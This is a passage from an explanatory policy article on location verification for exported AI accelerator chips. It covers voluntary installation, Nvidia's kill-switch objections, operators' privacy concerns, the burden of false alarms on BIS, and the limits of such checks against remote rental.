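Because installation was voluntary, the software could show that an honest operator's chips were in place but could not expose smugglers, who would not install it. Suppliers could, however, make installation a condition of sale. If an operator agreed and its chips then stopped reporting, the supplier would have a reason to stop further deliveries. This would not help trace chips already in China, because their holders have no reason to install the software.

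#### Objections and replies

Nvidia has opposed building chips with controls that allow remote interference. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch or a hidden way into a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Supporters of location verification reply that signing a random number does not require the power to switch off a chip or read its data. This is true of the method itself, but any program with privileged access to a server can have faults that an attacker could exploit. Publishing the code would let customers look for these faults.

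Suspicion about chip tracking can also reduce sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, while American lawmakers were proposing to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil might similarly worry about an American company knowing where its machines are. Such buyers have few alternatives for now, because Huawei's output is so small, but a tracking requirement would let other suppliers advertise chips without tracking.

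Operators also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because regular location reports could reveal how many accelerators a company has, when it installs them and how often they run. A more private system would send the full results to an independent body and give BIS only the serial numbers of chips that failed the test. That body would need funding and the trust of both the operators and the American government.

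False alarms may be the biggest practical problem. If a million chips took the test every month and 1% failed because of network faults, BIS would receive 10,000 alerts a month, far more than its few officers abroad could follow up. Grouping the results by site would help, since a bad cable might disconnect one rack for a day, while 5,000 chips from the same delivery that never respond need an explanation. Banks and government agencies that keep their servers off the internet would need another kind of check, such as inspections.

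A location test does not show who is using a chip. An accelerator in Johor would pass every month even if a Chinese company were renting it from Shanghai, so BIS would still need the operator's contracts and customer records to enforce the limit on remote access.
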